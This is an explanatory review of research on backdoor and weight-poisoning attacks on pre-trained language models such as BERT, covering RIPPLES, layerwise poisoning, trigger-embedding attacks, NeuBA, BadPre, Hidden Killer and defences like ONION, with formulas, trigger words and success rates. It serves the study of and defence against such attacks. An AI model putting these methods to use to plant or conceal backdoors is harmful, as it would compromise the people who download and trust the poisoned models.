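# How later backdoor research built on Keita Kurita's weight poisoning paper

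## The 2020 weight poisoning paper and what others took from it

Weight poisoning is an attack in which someone alters a machine learning model's parameters, or weights, before passing the model to a user. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) applied it to language models that the user then retrains, and showed that behaviour planted this way can survive the retraining. The paper is dedicated to the memory of Keita Kurita, who had recently died, and the later work is by other researchers.

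The kind of language system they studied is built in two stages. First, a company or laboratory trains a model on large amounts of general text, typically by making it predict words, and publishes the weights. Researchers call the trained model a pre-trained model, and the most important one here is BERT, which Google published in 2018. Then a user downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". The first stage costs too much for most users to repeat, so they start from someone else's weights.

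A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in which a model gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and acts normally otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a sentence structure. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might catch spam as well as any other filter, yet let through every message that contains the meaningless word "cf". Measuring the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail would not reveal the backdoor, because such mail does not contain "cf".

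Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors to deep learning in 2017, with image classifiers. Work on text followed in 2019, when Jiazhu Dai and colleagues inserted a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D movie into film reviews, which let them control a sentiment classifier. These attacks mostly poisoned the final model, the one the victim would run. A few researchers had studied models that the victim adapts first, but they either assumed that part of the network would stay frozen or planted a backdoor for a single input. The attack by Kurita and colleagues allowed the victim to retrain all the weights.

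### Poisoning a model that someone else will retrain

The attacker in this scenario publishes poisoned weights, perhaps as a mirror of a standard model or as a version specialised for some field, and waits for people to download them. The attacker knows the victim's task but not fine-tuning details such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Kurita and colleagues considered two cases for the data. In the first, full data knowledge, the attacker has the victim's fine-tuning dataset, as can happen when it is public. In the second, domain shift, the attacker has only a substitute dataset for a similar task, such as long IMDb film reviews in place of the victim's short review sentences.

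Write L_P for the poisoning loss, a number that is low when the model gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, and L_FT for the loss that the victim minimises in fine-tuning. The attacker looks for weights θ that make

L_P(FT(θ))

as small as possible, where FT stands for whatever the victim's fine-tuning does to the weights. The fine-tuned model also has to perform the victim's task about as well as a clean one would, or the victim may become suspicious.

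Solving this directly is hard, since judging any candidate θ means first solving the victim's own training problem. An obvious shortcut is to ignore the fine-tuning. The attacker inserts rare words into some of the sentences in a labelled dataset, changes the labels of those sentences to the attacker's class, and trains the model on the dataset. Kurita and colleagues adapted this baseline from Gu's image attack and kept the name BadNet. With BadNet, the victim's fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor, and the poisoned training may make the model worse at its real task.

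Their own training method, RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), comes from asking what one step of the victim's fine-tuning does to the poisoning loss. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so a fine-tuning step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L_FT. To a first approximation the poisoning loss then changes by

−η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, the victim's training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the training wears the backdoor away. RIPPLe therefore adds a penalty for negative inner products, and the attacker minimises

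L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

In a model with only two weights, the gradient of the poisoning loss might be (1, 0) and that of the fine-tuning loss (−0.5, 1). Their inner product is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5. A fine-tuning step moves the first weight up by 0.5η and the second down by η. Because the poisoning loss depends only on the first weight here, it rises by about 0.5η. The penalty is 0.5λ, which pushes the attacker's training towards other weight values. If the fine-tuning gradient were (0.5, 1) instead, the inner product would be +0.5, the penalty would be zero, and a fine-tuning step would lower the poisoning loss by about 0.5η.

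This reasoning covers only the first step of fine-tuning, and a real run takes many. An attacker with substitute data also has to estimate L_FT from a different dataset than the one the victim will use. To save computation, Kurita and colleagues treated the fine-tuning gradient as a constant when they differentiated the penalty, after preliminary experiments in which this did no harm. So RIPPLe is a heuristic, and only experiments can show whether it works.

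The second part of the attack, embedding surgery, is specific to text. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning hardly changes the vector of a word that rarely appears in the fine-tuning data, which is one reason to choose rare words as triggers. Another is that a common word like "the" would constantly set off the backdoor and reveal it. Before running RIPPLe, Kurita and colleagues replaced the vectors of their trigger words with the average vector of ten words typical of the attacker's class. They found these ten words by training a simple word-count classifier and favouring words that were frequent and strongly tied to the class, guessing that frequent words carry over better from one kind of text to another.

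For IMDb, the list begins with "great", "excellent" and "wonderful" and includes the number 7, presumably from reviewers' ratings. For genuine emails in the Enron collection, it includes "vince", "louise" and pieces of the company's name. The model thus starts with a trigger that it already represents much like a typical word of the target class, and RIPPLe trains from there. The combined method is called RIPPLES, where the S stands for surgery.

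### Results on BERT

Kurita and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the smaller of the two standard BERT models, using three tasks. The sentiment task used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and the attacker wanted the model to label negative sentences as positive. On OffensEval, the attacker wanted it to label offensive tweets as harmless. The third task was spam detection on the Enron emails. The triggers were the letter pairs "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". The attacker inserted one trigger into each attacked SST-2 sentence, three into each tweet, and thirty into each of the much longer Enron emails.

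The main measure is the attack success rate (the paper's term is "label flip rate"). It is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. For OffensEval and Enron, the clean score is macro F1, which averages over the classes and penalises a model for neglecting the smaller one. Each cell below gives the attack success rate and then the clean score, both in percent and measured after the victim's fine-tuning.

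| Task and data used for poisoning | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, full data | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| SST-2, IMDb only | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| OffensEval, full data | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
| OffensEval, Jigsaw comments only | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
| Enron, full data | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
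| Enron, Lingspam only | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

An unpoisoned BERT scored 92.9% on SST-2. The RIPPLES version made with IMDb data scored less than one point lower, so a victim who downloaded it would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The IMDb row is the strongest evidence for the new method, RIPPLES, which had a 100% success rate and 92.2% clean accuracy, compared with 14.5% and 83.1% for BadNet. That result is unusual, because BadNet also reached 100% success when Kurita and colleagues poisoned with Yelp or Amazon reviews, though with slightly lower clean accuracy than its rivals. On XLNet, another pre-trained model, BadNet's success rate was 94.9% with IMDb data but only 50.5% with Yelp. RIPPLES stayed at 99% or above in all these cases. The results suggest that simple poisoning often survives fine-tuning but sometimes fails for no obvious reason, and that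 RIPPLES is more dependable.

Spam detection was the hardest task to backdoor. BadNet had a 97.1% success rate on Enron, but its clean score was 41.0, against 99.0 for an unpoisoned model. It probably labeled nearly everything legitimate, and no user would keep such a filter. RIPPLe alone left the filter working but planted no backdoor, since its 0.4% success rate was the same as an unpoisoned model's. RIPPLES with full data reached 57.8%, but only with a much weaker penalty, tuned on held-out Enron mail, because the usual λ had kept the model from learning the backdoor. With the Lingspam data, success was similar but the filter was clearly damaged. Kurita and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that the signs of spam, such as talk of drugs and quick riches, are too strong for a few odd words to outweigh.

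The attack's success also depended on how the victim fine-tuned the model. Raising only the learning rate, from 2e-5 to 5e-5, cut the success of RIPPLES on SST-2 from 100% to 65%. Adding weight decay (a mild pull of the weights towards zero) or switching to another optimiser made no difference. Kurita and colleagues then combined the higher learning rate with smaller training batches, which made the differences between the methods clearer. With full data on SST-2, BadNet fell to 39.5%, RIPPLe to 50.5% and RIPPLES to 63.1%. With substitute data, RIPPLES stayed between 50% and 56%, and the others did much worse. XLNet was even harder to poison, and RIPPLES reached between 28% and 40% on it.

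They took this as a hint that fine-tuning at a learning rate close to where training breaks down could work as a countermeasure. But the attack still worked on half of the triggered sentences, so the defence was weak, and an unpoisoned BERT lost two points of accuracy under the same settings.

Under these harsher settings, they also tested the method's components. With full data, embedding surgery alone reached 38.6% attack success and surgery combined with BadNet reached 50.7%, compared with 63.1% for the complete method, RIPPLES. Doing the surgery after RIPPLe instead of before it gave only 34.9%. They concluded that RIPPLe and embedding surgery complement each other. Most of the results support this, but with Amazon data, BadNet plus surgery had slightly higher attack success than RIPPLES (57.2% against 55.8%), with somewhat lower clean accuracy.

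In two smaller experiments, placing the trigger at different random positions in the sentence made no difference, and company names such as Airbnb and Nvidia worked as triggers 100% of the time on SST-2 with full data, at 92% clean accuracy. A firm could in principle release a sentiment model that rates every text mentioning the firm as positive.

### The proposed defence

Kurita and colleagues compared downloading weights to running untrusted software. Their first suggestion was the usual precaution of verifying checksums. Checksums confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, so they don't help if the publisher is the attacker.

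Their second suggestion is to look for the trigger itself. The defender takes a sample of texts, inserts each word of the vocabulary in turn, records how often the word flips the model's answer, and plots this flip rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. Many words that sway a sentiment classifier are ordinary ones like "excellent", whose meaning explains their effect, but a rare, meaningless word with a very high flip rate is suspicious. On SST-2 and OffensEval, the five triggers stood apart from the other rare words in the plot. On Enron they were harder to pick out, because the attack had worked less well and the triggers flipped fewer answers.

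"Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models" says that its detection method depends on triggers being simple, and that triggers made of several words would probably require a more sophisticated one. Testing each word alone cannot find a trigger that needs two words together, and testing every pair multiplies the work by the size of the vocabulary. Company names are also harder to judge than "cf" because, although a high flip rate for "Splunk" would look odd to a human inspector, a name can have real associations with praise or blame.

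In an early discussion among practitioners on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models, Joe Davison asked whether people should really run the word-by-word test before deploying a model they had not trained. He also asked whether companies could safely use community models for spam and toxicity filters, and whether readers believed the explanation for the weak spam results.

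### What later researchers reused

Surveys treat the paper as the start of a line of work. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, describe it first among attacks on pre-trained models that target a particular task, which they distinguish from task-agnostic backdoors, planted without knowing the task. In their benchmark on SST-2, with "cf" at the start of each sentence, the attack has a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 91.10%. They also list the word-by-word test as a defence, but they group it with methods for cleaning a poisoned dataset before training a new model, and a user who has only downloaded weights never sees that dataset. Cheng and colleagues add that attacks that are tied to one task or rely on substitute data often fail because the model forgets the backdoor during fine-tuning. Li, Song and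 colleagues started from the same weakness in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, which aimed to plant backdoors deeper in the network.

Much of the paper's influence came through its experimental set-up. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a defence that deletes out-of-place words, opened with "cf" as its example of a trigger and credited Kurita's paper with the text version of BadNet. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, reused all five letter pairs for its comparison methods. Both papers used RIPPLES as a baseline and adopted the test after clean fine-tuning, in which the researcher poisons BERT, trains it again on clean data as an unsuspecting user would, and only then measures the backdoor.

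However, they adopted that test in its easier form, with the same task's data for both the poisoning and the later fine-tuning. In the *ONION* experiments, plain BadNet still succeeded on 99.89% of triggered SST-2 sentences after clean fine-tuning, against 100% for RIPPLES. This matches the 2020 result for full data, so a comparison of this kind shows very little of the benefit the penalty and the surgery were meant to provide. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, still used the substitute-data version, where the methods had differed most. They poisoned models with IMDb reviews and had the victim fine-tune on SST-2, as in the 2020 experiment, but their victim used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the downloaded weights frozen and trains small additions to them. LoRA removes backdoors less well than retraining all the weights, as the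 2020 experiments did, so those experiments may understate the danger for LoRA users.

Over time, the trigger words borrowed from Kurita's paper have become less connected to it. Luong and Chen use "mn" as a trigger and attribute it to Gu's BadNets paper, which was about images. *STAR* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors in the step-by-step reasoning of large language models, uses "cf" as the trigger in instructions that tell a model to alter its final answer.

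*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) has a looser connection to RIPPLe's gradient idea. It also tries to make the victim's training reinforce the backdoor, but RIPPLe fixes the trigger and adjusts the weights, while Cui and colleagues first search for trigger words whose poisoning gradient lines up with the clean one. In one of their tests, the two gradients had a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated) of 0.20 for BadNet, whose success fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. With optimised triggers, the similarity was 0.60 and success stayed at 100%. These results are decent support for the reasoning behind RIPPLe, though Cui and colleagues trace the principle to work on continual learning and data poisoning, and cite the 2020 paper only as an example of weight editing.

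Researchers still cite the paper but disagree about what kind of attack it describes. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a study of whether language models can edit a backdoor directly into another model's weights, credits Kurita and colleagues with showing that backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but groups them with researchers who poison training data. Cui and colleagues instead group them with those who modify weights directly. Both classifications are partly right, because RIPPLe trains on poisoned examples with an altered loss, while embedding surgery writes new values straight into the model.

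## Backdoors that last longer and do not depend on the task

RIPPLES was sensitive to the victim's learning rate, used single words that a defender could search for, and required labelled data for the victim's task or a similar one. Five papers from 2021 each tried to remove at least one of these limitations.

### Poisoning every layer

BERT passes a text through twelve layers in sequence. Each layer computes a vector for every word piece and for a special classification token at the start, which represents the text as a whole. The victim's classifier normally reads only the last layer's vector for the classification token.

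Li and colleagues argued that fine-tuning can erase a backdoor because it changes the upper layers most, and an attacker who measures the poisoning loss at the last layer also mostly changes those layers. The lower layers handle more general features of language and change much less, so a backdoor there should last longer.

They therefore applied one small classifier to the classification token's vector after every layer and added up the losses. At each layer, the training pushes clean text towards its true label and triggered text towards the attacker's label. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the clean and triggered inputs, which seems to be a slip.)

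To see which layers held the backdoor, they compared sentences containing the trigger "cf" with the same sentences containing "nm", which is equally meaningless but not a trigger. In a fine-tuned model poisoned with RIPPLe, the classification vectors of the two versions were almost the same in the lower layers. In a model poisoned at every layer, the vectors differed from the first layers onwards, and the trigger lost some of its effect only in the top few.

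Li and colleagues also used triggers made of two words, such as "cf" and "bb" in the same sentence. An extra loss term trains the model to give the correct label when only one of them is present. In their tests, one word alone no longer flipped the model's answers. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so a defender would have roughly 450 million pairs to try.

The main sentiment test used a learning rate of 1e-4, which is above the normal range for BERT, because all the methods compared worked at the usual rate of 2e-5. On SST-2 with full data, RIPPLe succeeded on 18.0% of triggered sentences and layerwise poisoning on 56.5%, while an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label on 8.9%. Two-word triggers succeeded 54.5% of the time. Layerwise poisoning also reduced clean accuracy more, to 89.5%, compared with 91.0% for RIPPLe and 92.5% without poisoning.

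The comparison is not quite fair to the 2020 attack, because the baseline left out embedding surgery. Li and colleagues gave as their reason that surgery changes the vectors of popular words, but it only reads those vectors and overwrites the ones for the rare trigger words. Surgery had helped in the harsher tests of 2020, so some of the gap between 18.0% and 56.5% may come from leaving it out.

Layerwise poisoning sometimes failed to transfer between datasets. When a model was poisoned with Lingspam and fine-tuned on Enron at a learning rate of 5e-5, the attack succeeded on 2.4% of triggered emails, compared with 1.6% for RIPPLe. Two-word triggers succeeded on 32.2%. Li and colleagues guessed that a learned link between two words is harder to erase, but they did not test this. Text length also mattered. When a model was poisoned on SST-2 and fine-tuned on the much longer IMDb reviews, one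 trigger per review worked 15.0% of the time and ten triggers worked 55.7% of the time.

Layerwise poisoning did better in a later comparison. In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors using SST-2 and then fine-tuned the models on six datasets, including SST-2. The average success rate was 54.55% for RIPPLES and 95.17% for layerwise poisoning. On Enron, the rates were 27.67% and 98.26%. Du, Li and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 2e-5, which probably explains much of the difference from the failed Lingspam transfer. Poisoning the lower layers therefore seems to help a backdoor survive a change of task, although the method's designers wanted backdoors to survive a higher learning rate.

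### Changing only the trigger's vector

By contrast, the attack in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) changes only one word's vector, which in BERT is 768 of about 110 million parameters.

Embedding surgery also overwrites the trigger's vector, but with an average of other words' vectors, and only as a starting point for RIPPLe. Yang and colleagues instead optimize the vector by gradient descent. They insert the trigger into many sentences, measure how the loss for the attacker's label depends on the trigger's vector, and adjust that vector while keeping all other weights fixed. The result need not resemble the vector of any real word. After each step they rescale it to its original length, so that an unusual length does not reveal the trigger.

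A text without the trigger goes through exactly the same calculation as before, so a backdoored classifier that someone uses directly keeps its clean accuracy. Further fine-tuning should have little effect on this, as long as the trigger does not occur in the victim's data.

Yang and colleagues compared the attack with BadNet and RIPPLES after fine-tuning on clean data. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy, in percent. Unpoisoned models scored 92.7% on SST-2 and 93.4% on IMDb.

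| Fine-tuning data / poisoning data | BadNet | RIPPLES | Trigger's vector only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 / SST-2 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.5 | 100 / 92.4 |
| SST-2 / IMDb | 94.2 / 92.7 | 99.5 / 92.2 | 100 / 93.2 |
| IMDb / IMDb | 98.6 / 93.8 | 98.1 / 88.7 | 98.8 / 93.5 |
| IMDb / SST-2 | 34.6 / 93.8 | 98.2 / 88.6 | 98.3 / 93.7 |

The new attack succeeds only slightly more often than RIPPLES, but it avoids a loss of almost five points of accuracy on IMDb. In the same table, BadNet succeeded 94.2% of the time when the attacker poisoned with IMDb reviews and the victim fine-tuned on SST-2. Kurita and colleagues had measured 14.5% for the same pair of datasets in 2020, so their low figure evidently depended on details of the training.

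Yang and colleagues also removed the need for task data. The attacker inserts the trigger into passages from Wikipedia and trains the trigger's vector on them. They reasoned that a word that forces the target label in almost any text will also force it in a film review. On SST-2, the attack worked every time and left accuracy at 92.55%, whereas BadNet trained on the same kind of text cut it to 62.39%. Short passages gave poor results on IMDb and Amazon reviews, so the attacker needed longer ones.

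A data-free attack still depends on the task. It starts from a classifier already trained for that task, because otherwise there is no label to aim at. Yang and colleagues tested the data-free version only on finished models, with no fine-tuning afterwards. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, the version with task data averaged 40.70% across the six datasets but only 1.49% on Enron, about what an unpoisoned model scores. This would be expected, since a vector that pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" has no particular meaning in a spam filter.

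Yang and colleagues advised users to run a word-by-word test much like the one in Kurita's 2020 paper. Such a test suits an attack that puts the whole backdoor into a single word.

### Tying triggers to output vectors

An attacker building a task-agnostic backdoor does not know what labels the victim will use, so the backdoor has to work without them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, solved this by targeting the vector that BERT passes to the classifier. Their method, NeuBA ("neuron-level backdoor attack"), trains the model to produce a fixed vector, chosen in advance, for any text containing a certain trigger, while ordinary pre-training continues to keep the model useful. When the victim later adds a classifier, the classifier receives the same vector for every text with that trigger and so gives them all the same label.

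The attacker cannot know in advance which label the trigger will produce. Suppose the output has only two numbers and the trigger always produces v = (1, 1). The victim's classifier computes w · v + b and labels the input "spam" if the result is positive. If fine-tuning ends with w = (0.9, −0.4) and b = 0.1, the score is 0.6 and the trigger gets the label "spam". Another victim, starting from different random values, might end with w = (−0.6, 0.2) and the same b, which gives a score of −0.3 and the label "legitimate". The attacker has to wait until the model is in use and send it the trigger to find out which label it gives.

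For this reason the attacker plants several triggers with very different vectors. In the example, a second trigger that produces (−1, −1) would score −0.4 with the first victim and 0.5 with the second, so the two triggers produce different labels with each victim. This is not guaranteed, because both triggers would produce "spam" if b were 1 for the first victim.

Zhang and colleagues used six mathematical symbols as triggers for BERT. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the best trigger for one label succeeded 100% of the time and the best for the other 93.0%. Accuracy on clean text was 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for an unpoisoned model. Results were similar for toxic posts and the Enron emails, and the success rate reached 100% on image models. The success rate on text fell at higher learning rates, as it had for RIPPLES.

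They initially claimed that a user cannot remove the backdoor by resetting the upper layers to random values, but their results for BERT are mixed. Resetting the pooler, a small layer between the last main layer and the classifier, lowered the attack's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 58.0% for one label and from 93.0% to 7.2% for the other.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related attack that used a frozen copy of the clean model. On clean text, the attacked model was trained to reproduce all of the copy's output vectors. On triggered text, it was trained to produce a fixed vector for the classification token and match the copy's vectors for all other tokens. The fixed vectors consisted of blocks of +1 and −1. The better of two arrangements used every combination of signs for three blocks, which made eight triggers.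 On a dataset of news articles in four classes, these triggers covered 95% of the labels on average. On YouTube data with nine classes, they covered 67.8%, and doubling the number of triggers raised this to 82%.

To compare attacks on texts of different lengths, Shen and colleagues counted how many times they had to insert a trigger before the label flipped. They prepared RIPPLES with SST-2, where both it and their own attack needed one insertion. On IMDb, their attack needed 1.53 insertions on average and RIPPLES needed 4.03. On Twitter posts, which the classifier checked for abuse, the averages were 1.14 and 6.27. The IMDb comparison is fairer because the task is still sentiment classification. RIPPLES was not made for abuse detection, and its high count on Twitter shows how much less effective it is when the task changes. Spam detection on Enron was difficult for both attacks, which needed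 5.02 and 9.30 insertions.

Shen and colleagues also tested the backdoored BERT that the NeuBA team had released, and found an average success rate of 31.0% over its six triggers, compared with 78.3% for their own method. One symbol worked 98.7% of the time, but none of the others reached 30%. The original results were higher partly because Zhang and colleagues' headline figures cover only the best trigger for each label. But they also measured each trigger separately over several fine-tuning runs and found success close to 100% in most cases, which conflicts with Shen and colleagues' results. Du and colleagues trained their own version of NeuBA and also got low success rates, such as 11.92% on SST-2, compared with 9.58% for a clean model. Both retests come from teams with rival methods, but they suggest that NeuBA's triggers survive fine-tuning less reliably than the original experiments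 indicated.

The attack by Shen and colleagues weakens as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. Most of their tests used 8,000 examples. With 128,000, some of the triggers had lost most of their effect, and with 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Repeating the same data for up to 25 passes weakened the attack much less. Shen and colleagues pointed out that most classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples.

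Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a trigger should be rare. Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overwrite common triggers, and Zhang and colleagues found that symbols and words absent from the fine-tuning data lasted best. But when Shen and colleagues planted "the" as a trigger and fine-tuned on Amazon reviews in which it occurred 40,124 times, they still needed only 1.72 insertions on average to set off the backdoor, compared with 8.40 for "great" and 14.8 for "bad". They suggested that fine-tuning mainly changes how the model treats words that matter for the task, however common they are. Ordinary text could still set off the backdoor by accident, but only if it contained "the" often enough.

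In another experiment, they swapped the word vectors of a clean and a backdoored model. The backdoored layers still produced the attacker's output with clean word vectors, while the clean layers behaved normally with backdoored ones. The backdoor was therefore in the layers, whereas the attack by Yang and colleagues is entirely in a word vector. A defender would need to check both the layers and the word vectors to catch both attacks.

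With fixed vectors, the label each trigger leads to still depends partly on chance. When Du and colleagues planted three triggers using the better arrangement from Shen and colleagues, all three led to the same label on the Twitter dataset. Their own attack, UOR, learns the vectors during training by pulling texts with the same trigger together and pushing the groups apart. Combining this method with an automatic search for trigger words raised the average success across labels from 24.14% to 75.80% on a dataset with ten topics.

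### Teaching the model wrong words

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) planted a backdoor through BERT's pre-training exercise, in which the model fills in hidden words. When a text contains a trigger, the attacker replaces the correct answer with a random word. The model learns to represent such texts badly, and any model the victim builds from it inherits the problem. The triggers for the standard model were the five letter pairs from Kurita's 2020 paper.

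Because the attack does not target a classifier, Chen and colleagues could test it on a wider range of tasks. They used eight tasks from GLUE (a collection of tests of English understanding that includes SST-2), the question-answering dataset SQuAD 2.0, and CoNLL-2003, which tests whether a model can find the names of people, places and organisations. When the input contained a trigger, the backdoored model scored roughly 20% to 100% lower than a clean model on the same input. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.20% to 51.26%, about the level of guessing, and the SQuAD 2.0 score fell from 74.95 to 60.94. The 100% drop was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, but the inserted letters alone had already cut a clean model's score on that task from 54.17 to 32.30.

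On text without triggers, most scores fell by about 1% or less. The largest drop was 7.69%, on RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Chen and colleagues also tried teaching the model antonyms instead of random words, but this did not produce a usable backdoor. They suspected that antonyms fit into the same contexts as the correct words, so the model's representation of the text hardly changes.

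Du and colleagues objected that BadPre differs from a backdoor attack because it disrupts a model's outputs without steering them to a particular label. The objection is fair for an attacker who wants a spam filter to let a message through, since a wrong answer on legitimate mail is of no use. But the trigger sometimes does produce a fixed label. On MRPC, a GLUE task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell to 31.62% and the F1 score to zero, which is the result of answering "no" every time. The attacker did not choose that label and, as with NeuBA, could only find it out afterwards.

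### Competing claims to be first

All three task-agnostic papers claim to be first. Zhang and colleagues posted *Red Alarm* in January 2021 and called its attack, NeuBA, the first of this kind to poison pre-trained weights without access to the victim's data. In October, Chen and colleagues described BadPre as "the first task-agnostic backdoor attack against the pre-trained NLP models". They discussed the work of Kurita and colleagues and Li and colleagues but did not cite NeuBA. Shen and colleagues, whose conference paper appeared in November, claimed to be the first to attack pre-trained language models without task-specific labels, although they compared their method with NeuBA in the same paper. NeuBA was the earliest of the three, and BadPre was the first of them tested on question answering. NeuBA also covered image models from the start. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a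 backdoor for image models that becomes active when the user fine-tunes them, cites *Red Alarm*.

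## Less visible triggers and the defences against them

The attacks described so far insert words or symbols that often look out of place in a text. A person would probably notice "cf" in the middle of a film review, and a program can detect it too. ONION, the defence by Qi and colleagues, checks for such insertions automatically.

### Deleting words that do not fit

ONION relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. It uses GPT-2, a model OpenAI published in 2019, to compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence and the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence without its i-th word. The suspicion score of that word is

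fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

ONION scores each word by how much more predictable the sentence becomes without it, deletes every word that scores above a threshold, and passes the rest to the classifier. In the sentence "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition", the trigger "mn" scores 148.78. But ordinary words can also score highly. In other reviews, "soccer" scored 86.90 and the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, so any threshold low enough to delete "mb" would also delete "soccer".

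If a defender has some clean examples, they can tune the threshold to preserve accuracy on them. Otherwise, they can set it to zero, which deletes every word whose removal lowers the perplexity at all. Without this defence, RIPPLES succeeded on 100% of triggered SST-2 sentences after clean fine-tuning. The tuned threshold lowered that rate to 62.3% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.8 points, while the zero threshold lowered it to 16.9% and reduced clean accuracy by 3.3 points.

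Qi and colleagues also looked at 912 sentences attacked with BadNet, without further fine-tuning. ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of them, and the attack then succeeded 18% of the time. ONION missed the trigger in the other 222, and the attack always succeeded, no matter how many other words had been removed.

### Sentence structure as a trigger

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues designed a trigger that their own defence, ONION, could not find. The trigger is a sentence structure in which a subordinate clause is followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. For example, a paraphrasing program turns "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Every word in the new sentence is common and fits its neighbours, so deleting any one word does not make the sentence much more predictable, and ONION has no outlier to remove.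 The word-by-word test from 2020 should fail too, because inserting "when" into a sentence does not produce the structure.

*Hidden Killer* plants its backdoor through simple data poisoning. The attacker paraphrases some training sentences, discards clumsy results, gives the rest the target label and trains the model as usual. The paper changes the trigger but adds no new method for altering weights, and it has no counterpart to RIPPLe's penalty or embedding surgery. An attacker can still publish the poisoned model, so Qi and colleagues also measured how well the attack worked after clean fine-tuning.

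They chose a sentence structure found in only 0.01% of the SST-2 training sentences. When they tried one found in 32%, the attack's success rate without further fine-tuning fell from 96.9% to 88.9%. Kurita and colleagues had preferred rare words as triggers, and rarity seems to help with structures too.

The table compares the attack with RIPPLES after clean fine-tuning, with and without ONION. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy, in percent. Unpoisoned models scored 92.2% on SST-2, 82.9% on the tweets and 94.5% on the news articles.

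| Dataset | RIPPLES | RIPPLES with ONION | Hidden Killer | Hidden Killer with ONION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 100 / 92.1 | 62.3 / 91.3 | 91.5 / 91.6 | 91.3 / 90.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 99.7 / 80.5 | 50.2 / 81.4 | 99.0 / 81.3 | 98.0 / 80.9 |
| News topics | 98.9 / 91.7 | 64.4 / 90.7 | 99.5 / 94.3 | 94.3 / 93.7 |

Without a defence, RIPPLES did clearly better than Hidden Killer on SST-2, and the two were about equal on the other two datasets. With ONION, Hidden Killer still succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three. Qi and colleagues put the success rate of inserted triggers against ONION at about 50%. That is roughly right for the tweets, but across the three datasets inserted words and sentences succeeded between 49% and 84% of the time after clean fine-tuning. These tests used the tuned threshold, so they also understate how well ONION can work against rare words.

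People also had trouble spotting the new trigger. For each kind of trigger, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which ones a machine had altered. The annotators' F1 score was 72.5 for inserted words, 86.8 for an inserted sentence and 9.9 for sentence structure.

The paraphrases sometimes damage the meaning. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, tested a BERT model trained only on clean data. It classified 91.2% of SST-2 sentences correctly when they contained a rare-word trigger, but only 74.8% when the paraphrasing program had rewritten them. So some of the flips credited to Hidden Killer are probably errors that any model would make on such text. The original experiments did not measure how often an unpoisoned model makes such errors.

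Qi and colleagues tried two defences that rewrite the whole input. Translating SST-2 sentences into Chinese and back reduced RIPPLES's success rate to 53.0% but Hidden Killer's only to 83.7%. Rewriting every sentence into a plain subject-verb form reduced Hidden Killer's success rate to 56.6%, but it also lowered the poisoned model's clean accuracy by about ten points. Qi and colleagues considered both defences impractical.

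### Synonyms and look-alike letters

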